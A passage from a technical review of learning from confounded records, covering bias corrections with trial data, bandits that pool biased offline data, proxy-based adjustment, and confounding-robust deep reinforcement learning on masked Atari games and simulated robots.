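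The corrected estimates were consistently more accurate than estimates from the trial alone or the records alone, both with random forests and with ridge regression, a linear method. The forest result is the better evidence because, by the cancellation above, the ridge version can gain from the records only through details that the equations leave out, such as a penalty on large corrections.

This test also favors the method. If scores follow a bell curve, deleting the top half lowers the average by about 0.8 standard deviations in any group of children, so a nearly constant correction would be enough. Doctors' habits may not distort the records as evenly.

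### A correction of the wrong shape

In an invented example, a drug raises the recovery rate by 0.1 at every age. Wealth affects who gets the drug, most strongly among 50-year-olds and not at all among people aged 20 or 80. The bias in the records therefore rises by 0.01 per year of age from 20 to 50, then falls. The trial recruits only people aged 20 to 50.

| Age | True effect | Effect in the records | Fitted correction | Corrected estimate |
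|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| 65 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| 80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.50 |

Between ages 20 and 50 the linear correction fits perfectly, so nothing in the trial would make the clinic suspicious. But at age 80 the uncorrected records were right, and the correction makes a helpful drug look very harmful. The natural bounds would hardly help. If half of the 80-year-olds took the drug, and 60% of those who took it recovered compared with 50% of those who didn't, the bounds would allow any effect from −0.45 to 0.55.

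The size of the bias matters less than its functional form. *Prediction-powered Generalization of Causal Inferences* (2024) reports from simulations that strongly confounded records can still be useful if the bias is a low-degree polynomial. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) also combines a flexible model for the records with a simple correction from the trial.

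*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the clinic could use the trial to find errors in the shape, but not to rule them out. Suppose a test for whether the remaining bias stays within given limits for every patient wrongly certifies bad estimates at most 5% of the time. If the features are continuous, like exact age, the test will also certify good estimates at most 5% of the time. Whatever the trial's size, the bias could have a spike so narrow, say among people within a few days of one particular age, that the trial would probably miss it.

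Assuming that the bias has no such spikes avoids this problem. Fawkes and colleagues model the bias as a Gaussian process, a kind of random smooth curve, and report a range for the effect instead of a single number. In the drug example, that range would normally widen beyond age 50, where the trial has no participants. The range seems to reflect the uncertainty better than −0.50 does, but it still depends on a smoothness assumption that the trial cannot confirm.

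### When the learner can see what the records omit

Sometimes the missing factor is absent only from the old records. For example, a hospital may have removed patients' social background from its records for privacy, while its doctors can still ask new patients about it. Tennenholtz and colleagues study this case for a linear bandit, where the expected reward of each arm is a weighted sum of d features. The learner observes all d features in its own rounds, but the old records contain only L of them.

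The wealth example is the smallest case. Let W be 1 for wealthy patients and 0 for others, so that the drug's recovery rate is w₀ + w₁W. The true weights are 0.3 and 0.4. The files omit W, but 90% of the patients who took the drug were wealthy, so the recorded rate satisfies

0.66 = w₀ + 0.9 · w₁

This equation doesn't determine both weights, but knowing one gives the other. Suppose the clinic now tries the drug only on patients who aren't wealthy, and 30% recover. Then w₀ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.36/0.9 = 0.4, so wealthy patients should recover at a rate of 0.70, although the clinic has not treated any of them. An error of 0.05 in the trial result would change that 0.70 by less than 0.006, because most of the recorded patients were wealthy. If the clinic instead tried the drug only on wealthy patients, any error in the result would be nine times as large in the estimate for patients who aren't wealthy.

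With more features, the learner regresses the recorded rewards for arm a on the visible features. As the records grow, the coefficients approach

b = w_visible + R₁₁⁻¹ R₁₂ · w_hidden

where R₁₁ holds the average products of the visible features with one another, and R₁₂ their average products with the hidden ones, both among records of arm a. These are L equations for d unknown weights, so the learner has only d − L directions left to explore. If it knows both matrices, its regret over T rounds with K arms is at most of order (d − L)√(KT), ignoring logarithms. In the same analysis, a learner without records would have d in place of d − L.

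The records give R₁₁ but not R₁₂, just as the clinic's files don't show that 90% of the drug's recipients were wealthy. Using the population share of 50% instead would give w₁ = 0.72 and an impossible recovery rate of 1.02 for wealthy patients. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore let the learner query the old behaviour policy. For each new patient, the clinic asks the earlier doctors what they would have prescribed, without having to follow their advice, and counts how often they choose the drug for wealthy patients and for other patients. As with the physicians' intents in the casino section, the doctors must answer according to the same habits that produced the files.

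Estimating R₁₂ in this way weakens the guarantee by multiplying the regret bound by a factor that, in the worst case, grows with (L(d − L))^(1/4) and with the inverse of the probability of the behaviour policy's rarest arm. In the paper's simulations, which have 30 features and 30 arms, this factor could be 100 or more if 25 features are visible, while reducing the unknown directions from 30 to 5 lowers the bound only by a factor of 6. The worst case seems far too pessimistic, though, because with a million records, the learners that used them had much lower regret than those that did not, even when they had to estimate R₁₂ as they went along.

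Jaiswal, Keyvanshokooh and Cao (2025), in *Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling with Applications to Precision Medicine*, use a method that doesn't require questioning anyone. They assume that the records have many features, only a few of which matter for the reward, and that the hidden factors leave traces across the visible features. A regression method designed for such data estimates the visible features' weights. Thompson sampling then starts from these estimates and learns the hidden features' weights from scratch. In a synthetic test and one built from data on cardiovascular risk, this learner had lower regret than both ordinary Thompson sampling and the algorithm of Tennenholtz and colleagues. The method couldn't help the clinic in the wealth example, because the clinic's files contain no other features that could carry traces of wealth.

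### How a limit on the bias enters the index

A learner that never sees the confounder can still use the records if it knows a limit on their bias. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, give the learner a number V for each arm and assume that the arm's recorded and imposed means differ by at most V. Their work concerns any difference between old and new data, such as sales in another country. It also covers confounding because only the difference in means matters.

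Suppose an arm has n records with mean r and m trials with mean ȳ. The learner calculates the usual UCB index from the trials alone, and also a pooled one:

(n·r + m·ȳ)/(n + m) + margin for n + m observations + V · n/(n + m)

Records make up a share n/(n + m) of the pool, so they can shift its average by at most V times that share. The last term accounts for this shift and shrinks as trials accumulate. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, uses the lower of the two indices. If V is large, that is usually the trial-only index, and MIN-UCB behaves like plain UCB. Setting V = 0 and removing the trial-only index gives UCB-minus, the naive learner that Bareinboim and colleagues tested.

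For an inferior arm with imposed mean μ that falls short of the best arm by Δ, the records reduce the regret bound only if

V + r − μ < Δ

The direction of the bias matters as well as its size. If the records understate the inferior arm by exactly V, the left side of the condition, V + r − μ, is zero, and the records are as useful as unbiased data. If they overstate it by V, the left side is 2V. When the condition holds, the reduction is n·Δ·(1 − (V + r − μ)/Δ)², up to constant factors.

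If the learner uses the same V for two arms and the records rank them wrongly, the theorem doesn't guarantee any benefit from the records. V must be at least the amount by which the records understate the best arm, and some algebra then shows that V + r − μ is always greater than Δ. In the wealth and door examples, a valid common limit therefore stops the records from doing harm, but isn't guaranteed to make them useful. The benefit comes when records exaggerate or shrink the differences between arms without reversing them.

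Cheung and Lyu also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on Δ. Under it, records improve on plain UCB only if V is below roughly √(K/T), which is 0.014 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. Few people could vouch for a limit that tight. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* reports that a looser limit is enough in pricing. Revenue is nearly flat around the best price, so a small error in the estimated demand reduces revenue only in proportion to the error's square, and the bias adds V²T to the regret bound instead of VT. For T = 10,000, V then has to be below about 0.1 for the records to help, ignoring constants and the number of features.

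When the confounder has two values, the bias for an arm is the product of two differences. In the wealth example, 90% of the drug's recipients are wealthy compared with 50% of the population, and wealth raises the recovery rate under the drug by 0.4, so the bias is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A clinic that can put limits on both differences can multiply them to get V. But those limits require a judgement about how strongly an unrecorded factor affects doctors' choices and patients' recovery, and that judgement can be wrong.

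### A limit that is too small

In the example of the clinic whose doctors choose treatments by age, with a gap of 0.1 and 5,000 records, the 1,000 records of treatment 0 show a success rate of 0, which is 0.4 below the true rate of 0.4. The 4,000 records of treatment 1 show a rate of 0.375, which is 0.075 above the true rate of 0.3. A single limit on the bias for both treatments must therefore be at least 0.4 to be valid.

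The table shows how MIN-UCB behaves under different limits over 10,000 rounds. The calculations leave out chance variation and use the simple margin √(2 ln t / N) for N observations. The learner tries each treatment once at the start, and the middle column gives the round in which it next tries treatment 0.

| V | Returns to treatment 0 | Regret after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | about round 260 | 90 |
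| 0.30 | about round 1,000 | 104 |
| 0.25 | about round 2,750 | 275 |
| 0.20 | about round 13,300 | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | after about 500 million rounds | 1,000 |
| 0 | after more than 10^19 rounds | 1,000 |

With V = 0.40, the learner does about as well as plain UCB. With V = 0.20, half the true bias, it gives the worse treatment to nearly all 10,000 patients, as the naive learner did. Taking the lower of the two indices doesn't prevent this, because the pooled index for treatment 0 is too low.

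A small error in V does little harm here. The harm becomes serious when the best arm's recorded mean plus V falls below the other arm's true mean, which happens here when V is below 0.30. The learner can therefore understate the bias by up to the gap between the arms without serious harm. Beyond that, only the sampling margin can bring the learner back to treatment 0, and that margin shrinks as the number of records grows. At V = 0.25, having 100 times as many records would delay the return to treatment 0 from round 2,750 to beyond round 10^50.

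Cheung and Lyu tested MIN-UCB on four arms with 10,000 records of each. They varied how loose the limit on the bias was but kept it valid. MIN-UCB beat plain UCB when the limit was tight and matched it when the limit was loose. An algorithm that always used the pooled index did well only when the limit was tight.

### Learning the limit

Without a known limit, a learner can't be sure of improving on plain UCB, even if it tries to discover one during its trials. The proof by Cheung and Lyu uses two environments with identical records, like the two clinics with the same files. Arm 1 is slightly better in the first, as the records suggest, and arm 2 is better in the second. To beat plain UCB in the first, a learner must try arm 2 less often, which leaves it too little evidence to notice when it is in the second, even with unlimited records.

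Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) do learn a limit in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*. Their arms share features, and they allow a different amount of bias in each direction of the feature space. For example, a shop's old records might be reliable about the effect of price but out of date about fashion. They prove that a single number for the total bias isn't enough to tell whether the records already identify the best action or the learner still has to explore. When nobody supplies limits, their algorithm sets them by periodically taking the difference between its estimates from trials and those from the records, and adding the uncertainty of both.

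A limit learned this way can't help with a separate arm at the moment it is calculated. The limit is at least the trial mean minus the recorded mean, plus the trial mean's margin. Adding it to the recorded mean therefore gives at least the trial mean plus its margin, which is the plain UCB index. To certify that the bias is small, the learner needs the same trials that would have settled the question without any records. This is consistent with the guarantee of Han and colleagues, which gives the standard rate of regret in every case and a better rate only if the learned limit turns out to be tight.

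Two other recent algorithms keep one estimate from trials alone and another from the pooled data. *Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers problems where the learner picks several arms at once, such as the first people to reach in an advertising campaign. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) addresses problems with many steps, where the old data may come from an environment where actions have different consequences.

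| Algorithm | What it needs to know | Without that knowledge | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and Lyu | a limit for each arm | becomes plain UCB | four arms; better than plain UCB with tight limits, equal with loose ones |
| Zhou and colleagues | a limit for each arm | sets every limit to 1; learning it is left open | better than learners with only trials or only records |
| Han and colleagues | a limit for each direction | learns the limits, more cautiously | five arms and five features; largest gains where records cover directions with little bias |
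| Zhang and Sinclair | one limit on the change in the environment | assumes the limit is known | no worse than trials alone after large changes, much better after small ones |

The experiments are all simulations in which the researchers chose the bias, so they confirm the theory but don't show how often the limits assumed in practice would be right. Only Han and colleagues discuss what happens if the supplied limit is too small. They say that their theorem then doesn't cover the pooled part of their algorithm, which becomes just a heuristic starting point. The table above suggests that this starting point can be bad.

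The bias can also help. In some of Yang and colleagues' simulations, the records overstated the mean of the best arm and understated the means of the others, which made the best arm easier to identify. But a learner can't count on the bias to favor the best arm.

*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) assumes that there is no bias. Its algorithm alternates between an optimistic choice and a pessimistic one, the arm with the highest lower confidence limit. Pessimism protects a learner from arms that look good because of a few lucky records, but not from confounding. A lower limit on the recorded mean is not a lower limit on the imposed mean, so in the wealth example a pessimistic learner still chooses the drug.

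### Using traces of the confounder

A learner without trials or a limit can sometimes remove the bias with proxies, which are recorded signs of the hidden factor. Suppose the clinic's files omit wealth but say whether each patient owns a car and which of two districts they live in. Eighty per cent of wealthy people own a car, compared with 30% of others, but the clinic doesn't know these figures. It sees only this:

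| | Own a car | Recover |
|---|---|---|
| Drug patients, district A | 0.78 | 0.684 |
| Drug patients, district B | 0.70 | 0.620 |
| Whole population | 0.55 | ? |

Among drug patients, both car ownership and recovery rise linearly with the share of wealthy people, so the two districts lie on the line recovery = 0.06 + 0.8 × car ownership. At the population's car ownership rate of 0.55, the line gives 0.50, which is the correct recovery rate if everyone took the drug.

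The clinic learned E[Y | do(x)] without finding out who is wealthy, but this required several conditions. Among patients with the same wealth and treatment, the district must be unrelated to recovery, although it may influence which treatment the doctors choose. Among patients with the same wealth, car ownership must be unrelated to both the district and the treatment. Car ownership must also depend on wealth, and the drug patients in the two districts must differ in wealth, since otherwise there would be one point instead of a line. In general, the proxies need at least as many values as the confounder, and a matrix of their probabilities must be invertible. Weak proxies barely satisfy this and magnify errors. Here, independent errors of 0.01 in the two recovery rates would typically shift the answer by 0.034, because 0.55 is well outside the range of the two districts.

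Venkatesh and Malikopoulos apply the same idea to expected rewards in sequences of decisions, under similar invertibility conditions. They take the probabilities of the next situation from the expert's records, which average over the hidden context as it occurred when the expert chose each action. If the hidden context also affects the next situation, these probabilities still describe what follows an action the expert chose, rather than one that was imposed.

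## Atari games and a simulated robot with hidden information: does the problem persist at scale?

Most of the examples so far have had only a few actions and situations, so a reader can check their numbers by hand. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for problems with too many situations to list. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) hid parts of the screen in twelve Atari games to test whether hidden confounders also mislead this kind of learner.

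### Pong without the opponent

The demonstrator is a trained network that plays from the full colour screen and has a memory of earlier frames. The learner gets four recent frames in greyscale, with a patch over part of the picture. In Pong, the patch covers the score and the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is in a corner and can't return it. Records that omit the opponent therefore make shots to the centre look more effective than they are. The opponent's position plays the same role as the light in the door problem.

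Li and colleagues chose the patches by mapping which parts of the screen most influenced the demonstrator's decisions, then covering those that a player can win without seeing. The learner stored each step of the demonstrator's play as a masked picture, an action, a reward and the next masked picture. According to the paper's pseudocode, a random action sometimes replaced the demonstrator's.

All the learners are versions of the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which estimates Q(s, x), the total future reward after action x in situation s if the player acts as well as possible from then on. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. One learner played the masked game and used no records. Another used the data naively, training on the records as if they were its own play. The new method, Causal-DQN, trained on the same kind of records but assumed the worst about whatever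 was missing from them. Each learner had a million steps per game and five random seeds, and was tested with the masked screen.

| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | Own play only | Records, naive | Records, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | opponent's paddle, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | right half of the ring, score, time | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
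| Gopher | the gopher's tunnel, score | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| ChopperCommand | radar map, score, lives | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Breakout | score, lives | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
| Seaquest | score, lives | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |
| Mean share of demonstrator's score, all twelve games | | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

A naive learner with a memory of earlier frames did no better, at 0.09. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games despite seeing less. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the demonstrator relied on irrelevant parts of the screen. The scores are each learner's best averages, so they slightly overstate how well all of them performed.

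In Pong, Causal-DQN learned to place the ball in the corners, where the opponent can't return it. In Gopher, where the player protects carrots from a burrowing animal, the demonstrator followed the gopher underground. Causal-DQN couldn't see the tunnel, so it waited near the middle and moved when a hole appeared, which worked better.

### The worst-case update

Ordinary Q-learning takes a recorded step, in which action x in situation s gave reward y and led to situation s′, and moves its estimate of Q(s, x) towards

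y + γ · max_x′ Q(s′, x′)

Causal-DQN does the same for the recorded action, but it also uses the step to update every other action available in s. For those, the target is

a + γ · min_s″ max_x′ Q(s″, x′)

where a is the lowest possible reward and the minimum picks out the worst situation in the game. Averaged over many records, the estimate for action x settles at

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) · (R + γV′) + (1 − P(x | s)) · (a + γV_min)

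Here R is the mean recorded reward after x in s, V′ is the average value of the situations that followed, and V_min is the value of the worst situation. The formula uses the recorded outcomes when the demonstrator chose x in s, and assumes x would have had the worst possible outcome when the demonstrator chose another action.

Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived bounds of this kind for any given policy, and Li and colleagues extended the lower bound to the best policy. Zhang and Bareinboim's example is a grid where wind pushes the player. A demonstrator in the top left corner who feels the wind blowing south moves right, and the wind also pushes them down one square. If the records omit the wind, moving right seems to move the player diagonally. Three standard methods misjudged the value of a policy from such records, while the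 new bounds contained the true value.

In a bandit there is no next situation, so the terms with γ disappear. With rewards between 0 and 1, a is 0, and the formula becomes

Q(x) = P(x) · E[Y | x]

which is the lower natural bound that Bareinboim and colleagues use for the clipped UCB index. If rewards are only 0 or 1, it is also the share of all records in which the agent chose x and succeeded. The worst-case learner therefore picks the arm with the most recorded successes, however many failures came with them.

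### What caution costs

We can apply this rule to the earlier examples and to an invented case without confounding, in which the recorded agent plays arm 1 in 90% of rounds and wins 50% of them. It plays arm 2 in the other 10% and wins 90% of those.

| Records | Lower bounds | Worst-case learner earns | Naive learner earns | Best single arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, demonstrator with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 | A 0.54, B 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
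| Wealth | drug 0.33, no drug 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| No confounding | arm 1 0.45, arm 2 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Caution leads to the right button at the door, but in the wealth example it leads to the same wrong treatment as naive pooling. The clinic does gain a reliable lower bound. With enough records, the drug's true recovery rate can't be below 0.33, whereas the naive prediction of 0.66 was too high. In the case without confounding, the agent loses 0.40 per round by being cautious, and more records of the same kind would not help, because the agent rarely plays the better arm.

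Over many steps, the bound can also become very loose. Suppose the right move always gives a reward of 1 and leads to another situation of the same kind, while losing the game ends all further reward. With γ = 0.99, the true value of playing well is 100. If the demonstrator makes the right move with probability P in every situation, the lower bound is P/(1 − 0.99P), which is about 50 for P = 0.99 but only 3.8 for P = 0.8. The right move may still rank highest, but the predicted reward is a poor guide to the reward the policy will actually get. The method therefore suits records from skilled and consistent demonstrators.

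Causal-DQN also needs demonstrations in situations it can observe. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger demonstrator, which tended to fight in the right half of the boxing ring, which the patch hid. Causal-DQN then lost its matches, averaging −16.9. When they covered the left half instead, it reached the maximum of 100. Across all twelve games, Causal-DQN's scores rose in seven and fell in four with the stronger demonstrator. It averaged 55% of that demonstrator's score, while the naive learner still made almost no progress.

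The theorem behind the method assumes that the hidden factor at each step is independent of its earlier values. A paddle in Pong stays near where it was a moment ago, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the masked game. The program also searches only a random sample of situations for the worst one, so it can miss the true worst case. The high scores are evidence that the method works in these games, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

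### Did confounding cause the low scores?

The gap between 0.10 and 1.04 is too large to be chance. It is less clear that confounding explains it.

The learner that played the masked games itself also failed, although it had no confounded data. Li and colleagues say that its scores usually start to rise only after about three million steps, and the experiment ran for one million. That is too short to show how much harm the records do compared with learning from scratch. The naive learner scored lower than the learner without records in seven games, higher in four and the same in Pong.

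Breakout gives another reason for doubt. The patch covers only the score and the number of lives. Neither affects how the ball moves, and the missing bricks largely reveal the score, so there should be little confounding. Yet the naive learner, trained on the records of a demonstrator who scored 219, scored 1.2, which is below the 1.7 of random play.

A more likely cause in Breakout is poor coverage. The naive update takes the highest estimate among all actions in the next situation, including actions the demonstrator rarely tried there. If one of those estimates is too high by chance, the error spreads to the situations that lead up to it. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) treat coverage and confounding as separate problems in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. The worst-case update helps with both because it lowers the estimates for rare actions,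 whatever makes them rare.

The paper's score tables lack two useful comparisons. The first is the same learners run on records with the full screen, which would help separate the two explanations. If the naive learner still failed, the patch would not be the cause. The second is a learner that copies the demonstrator's usual action, since the worst-case rule also favours common actions.

### A hopping robot without its thigh angle

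A learner that can also run its own trials can use the records only to decide what to try first, and use the trial results to choose the best policy. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) try this on simulated robots.

The main example is Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. Eleven numbers describe its state. The demonstrators observe all eleven, but the learner doesn't observe the angle of the thigh joint. The learner has about three million recorded steps from demonstrators of three skill levels, and then takes a million steps of its own. It trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as the force applied at a joint. SAC scores about 3,500 with all eleven numbers and 1,450 without the thigh angle.

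Juliani and colleagues start from the opposite bound. They replace the lowest reward in the formula with the highest possible one, and the worst situation with the best. In a bandit, this gives the upper natural bound. The result, φ(s), is an optimistic estimate of the reward still available from situation s, and they use it to change the reward for each step to

y + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

This is called reward shaping, and φ is the potential. The learner gets a bonus as soon as it reaches a promising situation, without having to wait for the reward that may follow. When it moves on to a poor one, it pays the bonus back. Over a long run, the discounted extra terms add up to

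(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + γ(γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)) + … = −φ(s₁)

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains depends only on the starting situation, which the policy doesn't affect. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the best one stays the best. A bad potential can send the learner exploring in the wrong places and waste its trials. But it can't permanently exclude the best choice, as a wrong limit can in a clipped UCB index.

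In practice, φ only approximates the upper bound. Any exact force has probability zero, so Juliani and colleagues use probability densities instead, and search for good situations only near the current one. The argument above still holds because it works for any potential.

The paper's list of settings gives a discount factor of 1 in the shaping term but 0.99 for the learner. The potentials therefore don't cancel completely, which leaves an extra reward of 0.01 · φ(s′) at each step. For Hopper, the program multiplies the shaping term by 0.1 and caps φ at 100 times the largest recorded reward, so the extra reward could be as much as a tenth of the largest recorded reward per step. If the runs used these settings, shaping could have changed which policy was best.

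### Results on eighteen masked tasks

Juliani and colleagues compare their potential with two others that don't allow for hidden confounders. One comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which gives lower values to actions that are rare in the records, and the other from T-REX, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. They also test SAC with a memory of earlier steps, but without using the records. Scores are averaged over five runs, or three for the version with memory.

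| Robot and hidden variable | SAC alone | CQL potential | T-REX potential | SAC with memory | Upper-bound potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 1,344 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, forward speed | 3,321 | 1,038 | 2,862 | 2,878 | 3,183 |
| Hopper, all torso and joint angles | 304 | 557 | 310 | 460 | 305 |
| Hopper, turning rates of torso and joints | 372 | 422 | 367 | 3,468 | 1,442 |
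| HalfCheetah, forward speed | 896 | 373 | 615 | 7,939 | 1,103 |
| Walker2D, forward speed | 3,640 | 3,766 | 2,830 | 1,105 | 4,295 |
| Mean relative to SAC alone, 18 tasks | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Median relative to SAC alone, 18 tasks | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

With the thigh angle hidden, the upper-bound potential nearly doubled the score of SAC alone. But scores varied so much between runs that this gain is only about two standard errors, and the lead over SAC with memory is less than half a standard error. The upper-bound potential beat SAC alone in 15 of the 18 tasks, often by very little, and the typical gain across all 18 was 9%.

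The CQL potential made learning worse in 12 of the 18 tasks. This is better evidence about confounding than the Atari scores, because CQL already guards against poor coverage. But the CQL potential is pessimistic and the upper-bound potential is optimistic, so agents using them would explore differently even if the records were unconfounded. The paper doesn't report results for a CQL potential trained and used with nothing hidden. Those results would show how much of the harm comes from confounding.

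The version with memory did best in five tasks, including all three with HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. A network with a memory of earlier joint angles can estimate how fast the joints are turning, which probably explains the score of 3,468 when those rates were hidden, though Juliani and colleagues credit the smaller number of inputs. Memory did badly on the more complex robots. The upper-bound potential was best in eight tasks. In Hopper, it tended to help more when the hidden variable was more closely related to later reward, up to a point. With all the angles hidden, no method learned to hop well.

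Juliani and colleagues also checked that removing a variable creates confounding. They tested each Hopper variable and found that it was related to the demonstrator's action given the other variables, and to the next state given those variables and the action.

Both studies create their confounders by deleting inputs. They can show what happens to a large network when a demonstrator had information the network lacks, but not how often real records are confounded or how severely. Li and colleagues call confounding pervasive in real-world reinforcement learning, from robot demonstrations to the human feedback used to train language models, but their experiments don't test that. They also write that "scaling on confounded data does not scale performance". The Atari tests are weak evidence for this claim because they don't vary the size of the data set independently of the length of training.

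### More records, from different places

Liao and colleagues did vary the amount of data, but in much smaller simulations. They also made the problem harder by having the learner act in a new environment that does not exactly match any of its sources.

In an invented example, a hospital has records from two others and a blood marker that the treatment doesn't affect. At hospital 1, patients respond to the drug as they would at the new hospital, but the marker is distributed differently. At hospital 2, the marker is distributed as at the new hospital, but patients respond differently. The new hospital can combine the parts that carry over:

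E[Y | do(drug)] = Σ_w P₂(w) · E₁[Y | do(drug), w]

where w is the marker level and the subscripts give the source. If the drug cures 80% of patients with a low marker and 40% of those with a high one, and 20% of patients at the new hospital have a low marker, the answer is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48.

The records are confounded, so hospital 1's files don't directly give its interventional means. Liao and colleagues recover them with instruments, which are factors that influence the action but affect the reward only through it, like the randomised nudges in the UCB section. (Their full model also needs an instrument for the marker.)

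In the one-step simulation, the corrected method's error in estimating mean rewards fell from about 1.7 with 250 records per source to 0.085 with 16,000. More data didn't remove the errors of the other three methods, which remained at about 0.31 for naive pooling, about 0.30 for keeping the sources apart but ignoring the confounder, and about 0.24 for correcting for the confounder using only source 1.

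Liao and colleagues also simulated a problem with four states, four actions and five steps. As the data grew from 1,000 to 32,000 recorded runs per source, the corrected policy's shortfall from the best possible reward fell from 0.119 to 0.005, while the shortfall from naive pooling stayed near 0.44. A version that combined the sources properly but ignored the confounder levelled off at about 0.055, so most of the naive learner's shortfall in this model came from merging sources that work differently. When they lengthened the task, the shortfall from uncorrected confounding grew, while the corrected method's stayed roughly flat.

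These models satisfy the method's assumptions by design, with valid instruments and two complementary data sources, but the correction still needs a lot of data. With 250 records per source, its error was more than five times the level naive pooling eventually reached. With 1,000 runs in the longer task, its loss was about twice the level reached by ignoring the confounder. Weaker instruments increased its losses further.
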